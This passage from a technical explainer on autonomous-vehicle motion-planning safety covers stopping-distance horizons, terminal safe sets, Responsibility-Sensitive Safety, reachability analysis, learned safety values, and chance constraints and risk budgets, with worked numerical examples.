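$$\sqrt{30^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 105} = \sqrt{60} \approx 7.7 \text{ m/s}$$

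Braking can prevent the collision only until the obstacle is 127.5 m away. The planner first predicts the collision a quarter of a second later, about 6 seconds before impact. If it replans ten times a second, it runs two or three times in between without predicting a collision.

Even when the obstacle is 120 m away, the planner can wrongly rate emergency braking as safe. After 4 seconds of braking, the car has slowed to 16 m/s and is 24.5 m from the obstacle. The generated future contains no collision, and its time to collision of 1.5 seconds is above NAVSIM's 1-second threshold. But the car needs 32 m to stop from 16 m/s, 7.5 m more than it has.

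The car could still steer around the obstacle. By the formula for sampled curves, a 3 m sideways shift with a peak sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about 2.1 seconds, or 63 m at this speed. The half-second delay adds 15 m, so the car needs 78 m in total. The state at 120 m is therefore an inevitable collision state only if something blocks the space on both sides.

### How long the horizon has to be

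To leave room for braking, the planner must look at least as far ahead as the stopping distance. With a horizon of $T$ seconds at constant speed, this means

$$vT > v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T > \delta + \frac{v}{2a}$$

The time between planning cycles adds to this minimum, because an obstacle may come within range just after a cycle has started.

| Speed and road | Available braking | Stopping distance | Shortest horizon | Time to stop |
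|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, dry | 8 m/s² | 11 m | 1.1 s | 1.8 s |
| 10 m/s, icy | 1 m/s² | 55 m | 5.5 s | 10.5 s |
| 30 m/s, dry | 8 m/s² | 71 m | 2.4 s | 4.3 s |
| 30 m/s, wet | 4 m/s² | 127.5 m | 4.25 s | 8 s |

The braking part of the stopping distance and what LaValle calls the region of inevitable collision both grow with the square of the speed. Slowing down slightly can therefore make up for a short planning horizon. In the wet-road example, a 4-second planning horizon is just enough at 28 m/s.

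A planner whose horizon meets this minimum can detect the obstacle in time and still brake too gently. With a 4.25-second horizon, it detects the obstacle at 127.5 m, when only immediate full braking can prevent a crash. A plan that brakes at 3 m/s² has no collision within the horizon, but it ends 21 m from the obstacle at about 19 m/s, with a time to collision of 1.1 seconds. Stopping from that speed would take 44 m even with full braking. A planner that scores gentler braking higher could choose this plan and make the crash unavoidable.

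The planner can confirm that a stop works by simulating the car until it comes to rest, which takes 8 seconds here. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) concludes that a horizon equal to the stopping time is enough when nothing else moves.

Moving objects remove that limit, because a stationary vehicle can still be hit. Fraichard considers a robot on a line with an object approaching at constant speed $v_b$. To escape, the robot must stop and then reverse until it is moving away at the same speed, which requires an initial gap of

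$$\frac{(v+v_b)^2}{2a}$$

If the robot and an object approach each other head-on at 10 m/s each, and the robot can accelerate and brake at 4 m/s², the gap must be at least 50 m, compared with 12.5 m for a stationary object. Fraichard argues that a robot must in general reason over an infinite horizon, because the collision may come arbitrarily late. He says it must also account for its own dynamics and the future motion of other objects.

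Fraichard examined collision-avoidance methods used in museum-guide robots and automated wheelchairs, and none met all three requirements. These robots had moved through crowds without notable collisions, but he suggests, admitting that he is being provocative, that this was only because people got out of their way.

### When replanning is enough

In the van scene, replanning compensated for a 4-second horizon because the ego vehicle could still stop when the conflict first appeared. On the wet road, the obstacle comes within the same horizon too late for the vehicle to stop.

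Planning more often barely helps in the wet-road example. At ten cycles a second, the car travels up to 3 m before the planner detects an obstacle that has just come within range. Planning a hundred times a second cuts that distance to at most 0.3 m, but the horizon is still 7.5 m too short.

*A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes avoiding inevitable collision states as an accepted definition of safe planning, but its own planner limits the probability of a collision instead. It follows earlier research in replanning frequently, which is better suited to forecasts that go out of date because the actions the car carries out then rest on recent observations.

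### Deciding whether a crash is still avoidable

The distinction between avoidable and inevitable crashes also matters in law. A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act requires an automated car's accident-prevention system to avoid and reduce damage, and to give human life the highest priority if some damage is unavoidable. From this, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) infer in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that somebody must be able to determine formally whether a collision was avoidable.

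A car may mistake an avoidable crash for an inevitable one and prepare for impact instead of escaping, or it may recognize an inevitable crash too late to prepare. In the wet-road example, if the next lane is free, the first mistake could lead the car to brake in a straight line and crash when it could have swerved. If both sides are blocked, braking is still worthwhile because it removes 93% of the car's kinetic energy before impact.

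Investigators can determine whether a collision was avoidable after a drive, when they know how everyone moved. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) uses an optimizer to search for an evasive trajectory at each moment of a recorded drive. Three circles approximate each vehicle. The combined braking and sideways acceleration must stay within the tyres' grip, so a car that brakes hard has less grip left for steering. If no trajectory avoids the other vehicles, the collision was unavoidable from that moment.

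The method assumes that the other vehicles would have followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. It could therefore classify a collision as unavoidable when another driver would have braked to make room. A planner on the road has a harder task, because it must judge whether a collision can be avoided before it knows what others will do.

### Ending every plan in a safe state

A planner can avoid simulating every manoeuvre to a standstill by requiring, as a hard constraint, that each plan end in a terminal safe set. From any state in this set, the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely under stated assumptions.

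The simplest terminal safe set contains only states in which the car is stopped in a suitable place. In the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (October 2026), Derajić points out that every plan must then nearly stop the car by the end of the horizon. On the wet road, a 4-second horizon leaves 3.5 seconds for braking after the delay, so the planner would have no acceptable plan above 14 m/s (50 km/h).

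A larger set also includes moving cars that have enough room to stop. For a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, the condition is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The emergency-braking plan that starts 120 m from the obstacle fails this test because it ends 24.5 m away, when the vehicle still needs 32 m to stop. The same plan started at 130 m passes because it ends 34.5 m away. With this test, the planner can distinguish the two plans by simulating only 4 seconds, although a complete stop takes 8 seconds.

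This constraint doesn't force the car to brake early. From 200 m away, the planner can choose to hold 30 m/s for one second and then brake hard for three, which leaves far more room than the car needs to stop. The car follows only the first tenth of a second of that plan before replanning, so it keeps its speed. But the planner needs the obstacle's position while the obstacle is still beyond the end of the plan, so the sensors must reach farther than the planning horizon.

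The set works because it is control invariant, which means that from every state in it, some available action keeps the vehicle inside. To see why, let $m = d - v^2/2a$ be the distance that would remain after a full stop. Under full braking, $d$ changes at the rate $-v$ and $v$ at the rate $-a$, so

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{a}\,a = 0$$

Full braking keeps the margin constant, so a car with a positive margin can always keep it positive. But a car that can only brake cannot recover from a negative margin, because even full braking only stops the margin from shrinking further.

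Pek and Althoff extend the idea to traffic in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. They call a state safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. Because this definition is circular, they start with a car standing still behind a stopped vehicle and work backwards in small time steps. At each step, they add the states from which the car can reach the safe set one step later in time without a collision.

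Calculating the complete set this way takes too long while driving, so the planner uses two formulas to find a large part of it. One covers states with enough room to brake behind the vehicle ahead, and the other covers states with enough room to swerve into a free neighbouring lane. The planner may reject some safe states, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as the assumptions hold. The calculation took less than 0.3 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor in one test scene, and computing time grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

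In that scene, Pek and Althoff compared two plans for overtaking a slow car. Both last 3.5 seconds, and neither contains a collision:

| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Final position along the lane | 37.2 m | 39.9 m |
| Final speed | 10.3 m/s | 11.1 m/s |
| In the safe set? | Yes | No |

If the next car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from the start and the ego vehicle responds only after the plan ends, the first plan lets the ego vehicle stop about 1.6 m behind that car. Under the second plan, it would need about 2.4 m more room to stop without hitting the car. Both figures assume a straight road and the reaction time and braking used by Pek and Althoff.

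In another example, a car doing 13.5 m/s cuts in 12 m ahead of the ego vehicle, which is doing 20 m/s. The time to collision is 1.8 seconds, which seems comfortable, but if the other car then brakes as hard as it can, the ego vehicle can no longer stop behind it and must change lanes. Pek and Althoff calculate that the ego vehicle's time to react, which is how long it can continue before it can no longer change lanes either, is 0.15 seconds.

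### Keeping a fallback ready

Pek and Althoff's sets show that an escape exists, but the car also needs to have one ready to carry out. Derajić describes safety filters that accept a new command only if the car can still reach a terminal safe set afterwards. Otherwise, the filter changes the command or uses a backup it has already checked. A planner can do the same in every cycle:

1. The car starts with a checked plan, consisting of a tenth of a second of normal driving followed by a fallback manoeuvre that ends in the terminal safe set.
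2. While the car drives that tenth of a second, the planner looks for a new plan of the same form, starting from the state the car is about to reach.
3. If the planner finds one and finishes checking it in time, the new plan replaces the old one.
4. If it doesn't, the car carries out the stored fallback.

On the wet road, the fallback is full braking. Suppose the obstacle is 133 m away. Driving on for another tenth of a second takes 3 m and stopping takes 127.5 m, a total of 130.5 m, so the planner accepts the new plan. A tenth of a second later, the obstacle is 130 m away and another such plan would still need 130.5 m, so the planner rejects it. The car carries out the stored fallback and stops 2.5 m short of the obstacle. The planner has to simulate about 8 seconds of driving to follow the fallback to a standstill, but only for one manoeuvre.

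An induction proof shows why the car never runs out of checked plans. At the start, it is standing still in a safe place, and its plan is to stay there. Now suppose it has a checked plan $P_k$ in cycle $k$. After the car has driven the first part, the rest of $P_k$ is still free of collisions and still ends in the terminal safe set. Because that set is control invariant, the planner can add one more step that stays inside it. The next plan is therefore

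$$P_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \text{a new checked plan} & \text{if the planner finds one in time} \\ \text{the rest of } P_k \text{, plus one step in the safe set} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Either way, the car has a checked plan in cycle $k+1$, and the same argument applies to every later cycle. This gives the car the persistent feasibility that Gammelli and colleagues ask designers to build in.

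The argument fails if events differ from the forecast used to check the plan. If the planner considered only one future path for an oncoming car and its driver does something else, the rest of $P_k$ may no longer be safe. Pek and Althoff therefore check plans against every movement their assumptions allow, so new observations can only rule movements out. However, the set of possible movements grows with time, which makes the car more cautious.

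Pek and Althoff's assumptions include known limits on how hard other vehicles can accelerate and brake. They also assume that other drivers don't reverse, keep a safe distance, and don't speed up while being overtaken. If drivers break these rules, Pek and Althoff argue, the automated car isn't accountable for a resulting collision, but its occupants may still get hurt. The proof also assumes that the software is correct and that spare hardware takes over if a component fails.

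### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Manheim used in his argument for provable safety, applies similar reasoning to pairs of vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car following another and assume the worst permitted behaviour from both. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as it has to. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of at least

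$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a_{\text{acc}}$ is its highest acceleration during that time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the least braking the rear car then applies, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car.
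- The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car travels. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and it then brakes at 4 m/s². If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap is

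$$15 + 0.25 + 120.1 - 56.25 \approx 79 \text{ m}$$

These values are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the braking expected of the front car:

| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 45 m | 1.5 s |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| Unlimited (it can stop instantly) | 135 m | 4.5 s |

Assuming that the car ahead might brake harder protects the automated car in more situations but makes it leave a larger gap, which other drivers will fill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

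When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$ during the response time. It must then brake at no less than $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start driving while the gap is still too small.

The proof is again by induction. A car that has just begun to drive has a safe gap. If the gap later becomes too small, the formula guarantees enough room for the required response, so no collision occurs before the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument then repeats. In traffic with many vehicles, the car calculates the highest acceleration each neighbour allows and uses the lowest of these limits, which avoids analysing every combination of vehicles.

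A second formula covers cars driving towards each other. Each car is assumed to accelerate during its response time and then brake, and the one in the wrong lane must brake harder. In the van scene, the immediate pass ends after 4 seconds with the ego vehicle in the oncoming lane, 40 m from the other car, and both travelling at 10 m/s. If both respond within 0.5 seconds while accelerating at up to 2 m/s², and the ego vehicle then brakes at 5 m/s² and the other car at 3 m/s², the minimum safe gap is about 43 m. The final state is therefore already too dangerous, because the cars are only 40 m apart.

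The proof relies on several assumptions about the world, and small errors in them can have serious results. In the 79 m example:

- **Other drivers.** If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than at 8 m/s². In the extreme case of an instant stop, the rear car hits it at about 21 m/s.
- **Road grip.** If worn tyres limit the rear car to 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the worst case ends in a collision at about 15 m/s.
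- **Perception.** If the sensors overestimate the gap by 5 m, the rear car can hit the front car at about 6 m/s.

Even when these assumptions hold, following the rules ensures only that the car won't cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate why with a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane road. No action it takes can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and forbidding every such situation would mean keeping the car parked.

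### Reachability analysis

The formulas for following and oncoming cars depend on a simple lane layout. Reachability analysis can handle more general motion by calculating which states a vehicle can reach from a starting state. Calculating backwards from a collision gives the states from which a vehicle can't avoid it.

One form, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates a value for every state:

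$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, c\big(\xi_x^{u}(t)\big)$$

The function $c$ gives the distance to the nearest obstacle and is negative if the vehicle overlaps one. The minimum is the closest the vehicle comes to an obstacle during a given manoeuvre, and the supremum is the largest such distance over all possible manoeuvres. If $V(x)$ is negative, even the best manoeuvre leads to a collision. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle that it can only avoid by braking, $V$ equals $d - v^2/2a$, the margin calculated above. To allow for uncertain behaviour, engineers can assume that other road users move in whatever way reduces $V$ the most.

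A computer normally solves the problem on a grid of states:

1. It gives every grid point the current distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. It goes back one small time step and calculates the value that the best action would lead to from each point.
3. It lowers any result that exceeds the current distance, because a safe future can't undo a collision now.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the values stop changing.

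The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. If position, heading and speed take four variables per vehicle and each has 50 grid values, one car needs $50^4$ points, or about 6 million. Two cars need $50^8$, or about 39 trillion, which would take more than 150 terabytes at 4 bytes per point. Three cars need about $2 \times 10^{20}$. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables, and even those calculations take seconds to minutes. The result also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so the computer would have to start again whenever the sensors detected a new arrangement.

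Checking a limited number of manoeuvres is quicker but can miss the only escape. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, avoid this by considering whole sets of states, although their algorithm is for static surroundings. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* uses a related method to approximate the set of states from which a robot can stay safe. It extends the method to moving obstacles but concludes that permanent safety can't be ensured in general, and achieves it only in two special cases.

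### Learning the safe set

Engineers can do the slow calculation in advance and train a neural network to imitate the results. In *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning* (2025), Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues did this for small robots in unfamiliar but static surroundings. They collected 2,500 maps from a simulated warehouse, each covering 6 × 6 m, and expanded these to 20,000 by rotating and mirroring them. They then calculated $V$ on a grid for each map and used it as the correct answer in training.

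A large network, with about 4.8 million parameters, processes the current map once per planning cycle and sets the 3,601 parameters of a small network. The small network then estimates $V$ for any state the planner checks. The planner uses this estimate as a terminal constraint, accepting only plans whose last state has an estimated value of at least zero. The large network takes about 2 milliseconds to run, while calculating $V$ exactly takes 1 to 2 seconds on the same hardware.

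Training concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a small error matters most. The squared error at each grid point has the weight

$$w = 1 + 1000\,e^{-10V^2}$$

An error on the boundary counts 1,001 times as much as one far away. The weight falls to about 83 at $V = 0.5$ and is close to 1 at $V = 1$.

They then tested the planner on a delivery robot with ten arrangements of obstacles. The model of the robot has a constant speed of 0.5 m/s and a turning radius of at least 2 m, so it has to start turning early. A one-second horizon covers only half a metre. The two planners used for comparison relied on the distance to obstacles, one by requiring only that it stay positive and the other by also limiting how quickly it could shrink:

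| Horizon | Positive distance | Limited approach | Learned safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 s | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 s | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 s | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The figures show how often the robot reached its goal without colliding or getting stuck. With a short horizon, the advantage of the learned safe set is too large to be due to chance. At 3 seconds, it beats the better alternative by only one run out of ten. A longer horizon provides much of the same benefit, as the stopping-distance formula suggests, but a car at motorway speed needs a longer horizon than a slow robot.

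Derajić and colleagues acknowledge that learning removes the guarantee. If the network gives a state a value of 0.1 when the correct value is −0.1, the planner accepts a plan that ends in a state from which a collision is inevitable. The fallback induction also fails, because it requires that the robot can stay safe from every state in the terminal set.

Derajić's dissertation restores part of the guarantee through the design of the network. The correct value can never exceed the current distance to an obstacle, so the network learns only how much to subtract:

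$$\hat V(x) = c(x) - \hat r(x), \qquad \hat r(x) \ge 0$$

$\hat V$ is negative wherever the robot overlaps an obstacle on its map, even if the network is wrong. In front of the obstacle, however, a network error can make an unsafe state look safe. In the wet-road example, the braking car is 24.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 16 m/s. Subtracting its stopping distance of 32 m gives the correct value of −7.5 m. If the network subtracted only 20 m, $\hat V$ would be 4.5 m and the state would wrongly count as safe.

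The dissertation extends this design to moving obstacles, whose future positions the planner either predicts or limits by assumption. It also uses the learned values in a filter that corrects commands from another planner. The filter limits how quickly the safety value may fall:

$$\frac{d\hat V}{dt} \ge -\gamma \hat V$$

With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, a car driving at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle loses 30 m of margin per second, so the filter begins to slow it when 30 m of margin remains. The filter's condition also depends on the slope of the learned function, so the filter can allow a dangerous command even when the network has correctly classified the state as safe. If no available command meets the condition, the filter relaxes it and the guarantee no longer applies.

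Derajić reports that the method avoided collisions better than distance-based and hand-designed methods in simulations and in tests on ground robots and drones, especially with short horizons and moving obstacles. These robots are slower than cars and operate in simpler surroundings, so the results don't show how well the method would work in traffic.

His most recent method also avoids the grid during training. For many vehicle models, the best escape at any moment uses extreme inputs, such as full braking or full steering. The program therefore searches only sequences of extreme inputs, which lets it produce training examples for systems with up to 13 variables. No exact solution is available for systems of that size, so Derajić tests the learned function by simulating the vehicle from many starting states. This can reveal errors but can't rule them out in states he didn't test.

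## Crash risk that builds up over long horizons

A terminal safe set divides states into safe and unsafe, but the division holds only while other drivers stay within the assumed limits. In real traffic, nearly every state leaves some chance of a crash. That chance is usually tiny for any tenth of a second, but it adds up over the 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour of driving.

### A limit per step is not a limit per trip

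A chance constraint keeps the probability of a crash below a set limit. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, write it as

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_{i=0}^{T} (x_i \in \mathcal{C})\Big) \le \alpha$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of collision states, the union sign means "at any step from 0 to $T$", and $\alpha$ is the limit. This limit covers all the steps together, but many planners limit the risk of each step separately. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving*, for example, applies its limit to each road user at each time step.

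A limit per step can look strict and still allow a high risk per trip. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, and each carries a one-in-a-million risk of a crash before the next decision. If the risks are independent, the probability of a crash within an hour is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{36{,}000} \approx 3.5\%$$

Such a car would crash about once every 28 hours. To keep the risk per hour at one in a million, the limit per decision would have to be about 3 in 100 billion.

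Risks on the road are rarely independent. However they are related, the total risk lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all of them, here 0.0001% and 3.6%. Suppose one trip in a hundred starts with badly worn tyres, and all the risk comes from those trips, at one in 10,000 per decision. The average is still one in a million per decision, but the probability of a crash within an hour is 97% for a car with worn tyres and about 1% averaged over all trips.

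Dependence also matters within a single plan. Suppose a candidate trajectory overlaps a pedestrian's possible positions at ten successive steps, with a 1% chance of a collision at each. The total risk is 1% if the same 1% of futures accounts for the collisions at all ten steps, and 10% if each step's collisions occur in different futures. Planners often add the risks as a conservative estimate, using a rule called Boole's inequality. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) gives the resulting limit for each of $m$ obstacles at each of $H$ steps as $\eta/(mH)$, where $\eta$ is the total risk allowed. With a total of 0.1%, five road users and 40 steps, the limit is 0.0005% per road user per step, which may rule out reasonable plans.

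The sum also depends on how finely the planner divides time. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) notes that widely spaced steps can miss a collision between them, while closer steps push the sum further above the true risk. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) therefore checks each position along the path against a limit instead of using a total. However, *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) notes that limits on individual positions do not bound the probability of colliding at some point along the trajectory. A planner can avoid both errors by generating many whole futures and counting the share that contain a collision at any point, because each future preserves the dependence between steps.

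The number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of steps planned. Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, plan for an automated lorry among human drivers who choose from a short list of decisions. With two choices at each of six steps, a complete tree of futures has 127 nodes. With 40 steps, it has about a trillion endings. Börve and colleagues let the other driver choose only at a few fixed points, which cuts the six-step tree in their example to 19 nodes and four endings. The smaller tree leaves out futures in which the driver changes their mind between those points.

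Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022) explain in *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* that a chance constraint also does not account for how bad a crash would be. They use measures such as conditional value-at-risk, the average result over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Suppose two plans each have a 0.5% chance of a crash, one at 2 m/s and the other at 15 m/s. A 1% chance constraint accepts both. Half of the worst 1% of outcomes are crashes, so the average impact speed over that 1% is 1 m/s for the first plan and 7.5 m/s for the second, which gives the second plan a higher conditional value-at-risk.

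### How replanning can exceed the limit

Giving each plan a proportional share of the trip's risk limit may not be enough. Suppose engineers allow a 0.1% crash risk for an hour of 36,000 steps, and each plan covers 40 steps. Each plan's share is then 40/36,000 of 0.1%, or about one in 900,000.

Huang and colleagues show that limiting the crash risk of each plan doesn't keep the whole trip within that limit. The planner can put all of the allowed risk into the first of a plan's 40 steps. The car then carries out only that step, discards the safe remainder and makes a new plan with a new allowance. If this happens every time, the trip's total risk can reach 4%, which is 40 times the intended limit. In general, the total can exceed the limit by a factor equal to the number of steps in a plan.

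This is a worst case, and nothing in particular would lead a planner to reach it on an empty road. But a planning objective that always rewards saving time favors taking risk early, because that is when progress is available.

### The long-run crash probability

Engineers can describe everything that may follow a state with one number, the probability that the trip eventually ends in a crash. For a state $s$, with available actions $a$ and next state $s'$, it is

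$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a crash} \\ 0 & \text{if the trip has ended safely} \\ \min_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(s') \mid s, a\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is a probability, not a distance as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The last line means that the planner averages $V$ over the states each action may lead to in the next step, and takes the action with the lowest average. Those states get their values in the same way, so the one-step rule accounts for crash risk over the whole trip. The trip needs an end, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk that the car can't remove would make a crash certain.

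$V$ is 1 in an inevitable collision state and 0 in a terminal safe set, provided the set's assumptions hold. In most traffic states, $V$ is between 0 and 1.

With $V$, a planner can keep a short horizon and still account for what comes later. If $p$ is the probability of a crash within the plan, and $x_N$ is the plan's final state, the total crash probability is

$$p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(x_N) \mid \text{no crash so far}\,]$$

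In the van scene, suppose the planner compares passing now with slowing down first. The figures are invented, and both plans are equally safe for 4 seconds. The cost is 10,000 times the crash probability plus the delay in seconds:

| | Pass now | Slow down first |
|---|---|---|
| Crash within 4 s | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| State after 4 s | In the oncoming lane, 40 m from the other car | Behind the van at low speed |
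| Crash risk of each action from there | Brake: 2%; carry on: 20% | Stop: 0.1%; pass later: 0.3% |
| $V$ of the final state | 2% | 0.1% |
| Total crash probability | 2.01% | 0.11% |
| Cost without $V$ | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Cost with $V$ | 201 + 0 = 201 | 11 + 8 = 19 |

Without $V$, the planner passes. With it, the planner slows down, although it hasn't simulated a single extra second.

The minimum in the formula assumes the car will take the safest action from then on. If the planner would instead stay in the oncoming lane to save time, the risk after passing is 20%, not 2%. Engineers can replace the minimum with the planner's own choices, but they must then recalculate $V$ whenever they change the planner. Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, favour the safest-action version because a planner that overestimates risk behaves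 too cautiously.

### Discounting and risk budgets

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to learn such values, normally gives later events less weight. Engineers choose a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 and multiply by it at every step, so a crash $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ as much as one now. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, the weights are:

| Time until the crash | Weight |
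|---|---|
| 4 s | 67% |
| 10 s | 37% |
| 30 s | 5% |
| 60 s | 0.2% |

Discounting makes learning more stable and limits the effect of unreliable long-range estimates. But a crash in 30 seconds injures people as badly as a crash now. Suppose one plan has a 0.1% chance of a crash after 1 second, and another has a 1% chance after 30 seconds. Their discounted risks are 0.09% and 0.05%, so the planner picks the second plan, even though it is ten times as likely to end in a crash.

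Discounting also obscures how crash risk accumulates over a long trip. A risk of one in a million per step adds up to a discounted total of 0.01%, whether the trip lasts ten minutes or ten hours. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 gives a crash in 30 seconds a weight of 74%, but the learning program then has to estimate events much further ahead.

The planner by Huang and colleagues uses a risk budget for the trip instead, with no discount. The designers choose a starting budget $\rho_0$ and an allowance $\delta$ for each step, and the aim is to keep the crash probability over $T$ steps at or below

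$$\rho_0 + \delta T$$

With $\rho_0$ at one in 10,000 and $\delta$ at one in a billion, the bound for an hour is 0.0136%. In each cycle, the planner does the following:

1. It looks for a plan whose risk, including the risk of emergency stops along the way, fits within the remaining budget.
2. If it finds one, it carries out the first action and subtracts the risk of that action and of an emergency stop straight after it.
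3. If it doesn't, it makes an emergency stop, or stays stopped.
4. It adds $\delta$ to the budget and starts again.

A planner that uses up its risk budget early can't get a new one by replanning. The same risk also uses the same amount of the budget in the last minute as in the first. But a car that uses most of its budget at one difficult junction may have to stop at the next, even if the risk there is small. The planner also deducts the risk of emergency stops that it never makes. If a stop would carry a risk of one in 100 million at every step, these deductions total 0.036% in an hour, even if the car never makes an emergency stop.

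The proof depends on accurate forecasts, which Huang and colleagues assume engineers have validated separately. The proof also counts a stationary car as safe even if another vehicle hits it. A car that makes an emergency stop in a fast lane therefore counts as safe once it has stopped, though its passengers are then in danger.

Huang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated driving tasks and demonstrated it on a heavy lorry. They report that it met its risk bound and drove less cautiously than other methods that also met the bound. Their employer, ISEE, applied for a patent on the idea. The application, *Safe Non-conservative Planning For Autonomous Vehicles* (Baker, Huang and colleagues, 2022), adds that the vehicle could carry unused risk budget over to its next task or raise an alert based on how much remains.

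### Learning the probability from experience

A computer can't calculate $V$ on a grid for real traffic, for the same reason that it can't calculate reachability there. Researchers therefore train a network, called a safety critic, to estimate it. In its simplest form, the network compares its estimate for each state with what came next and moves part of the way towards it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \beta\,\big(V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

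The learning rate $\beta$ sets how far each update moves an estimate. With $\beta = 0.1$ and all estimates starting at 0, a crash raises the estimate for the state just before it to 0.1. The next time the car moves from an earlier state into that one, the earlier state's estimate rises to 0.01. Information about the crash moves back one step at a time, so it has to move 100 steps to reach a state 10 seconds earlier.

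In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a critic estimates the expected future penalty for unsafe events, and training reduces that penalty. This lowers risk on average once training has finished, but it doesn't keep the car out of a dangerous state at a particular moment, so the method adds a short-term constraint on the states the car may enter next.

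Rare crashes make a critic hard to train. Suppose a state leads to a crash one time in a million. Estimating that probability to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes, and so 100 million simulated runs. At 10 seconds each, that is about 32 years of simulated driving for a single starting state. Engineers can make crashes more common in training, but they then have to correct for the same bias that affects a world model trained on too many crash clips.

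Standard reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to safety because it maximizes a sum of rewards, while the probability of staying safe is a product over time. A single crash makes the whole run unsafe, however many safe steps it contains. Hoshino and Nakahira solve this problem by including the remaining time in the state and ending the run at a crash. The reward is 1 if time runs out without a crash and 0 otherwise. The average total reward then equals the probability of staying safe, as *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (2024) also shows, and no discount is needed.

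The reward is now correct but very sparse. Hoshino and Nakahira add information from physics. If $\Psi$ is the highest achievable probability of staying safe until a fixed end time, then for a system with continuous random disturbances it satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial t} = \max_u \Big[ f(x,u)\cdot\nabla\Psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma\sigma^{\top}\nabla^2\Psi\big) \Big]$$

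Here $f$ describes how the controls $u$ change the state, and $\sigma$ gives the size of the disturbances. The equation is the continuous version of looking one step ahead. It relates each state's value to those of its neighbours, so a network constrained to satisfy it can infer the risk of states that no run has visited, and long-term risk from short runs.

The equation alone is not enough because a constant $\Psi$ makes both sides zero, so a network can satisfy it almost everywhere without capturing the danger. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) found that training mainly on the equation can produce such nearly constant solutions, so they start with ordinary reinforcement learning and introduce the equation gradually. Their main test was a car in a controlled sideways slide, or drift, described by eight variables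 including time. Grid methods can usually handle only four or five. The learned function identified the states from which the car could recover the drift, and simulated runs agreed with it.

The equation assumes many small, continuous disturbances, such as an uneven road surface. Unlike this test, traffic also involves sudden changes, such as a pedestrian's decision to step out, so a model of traffic would need extra terms for them.

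### Using the probability as a constraint

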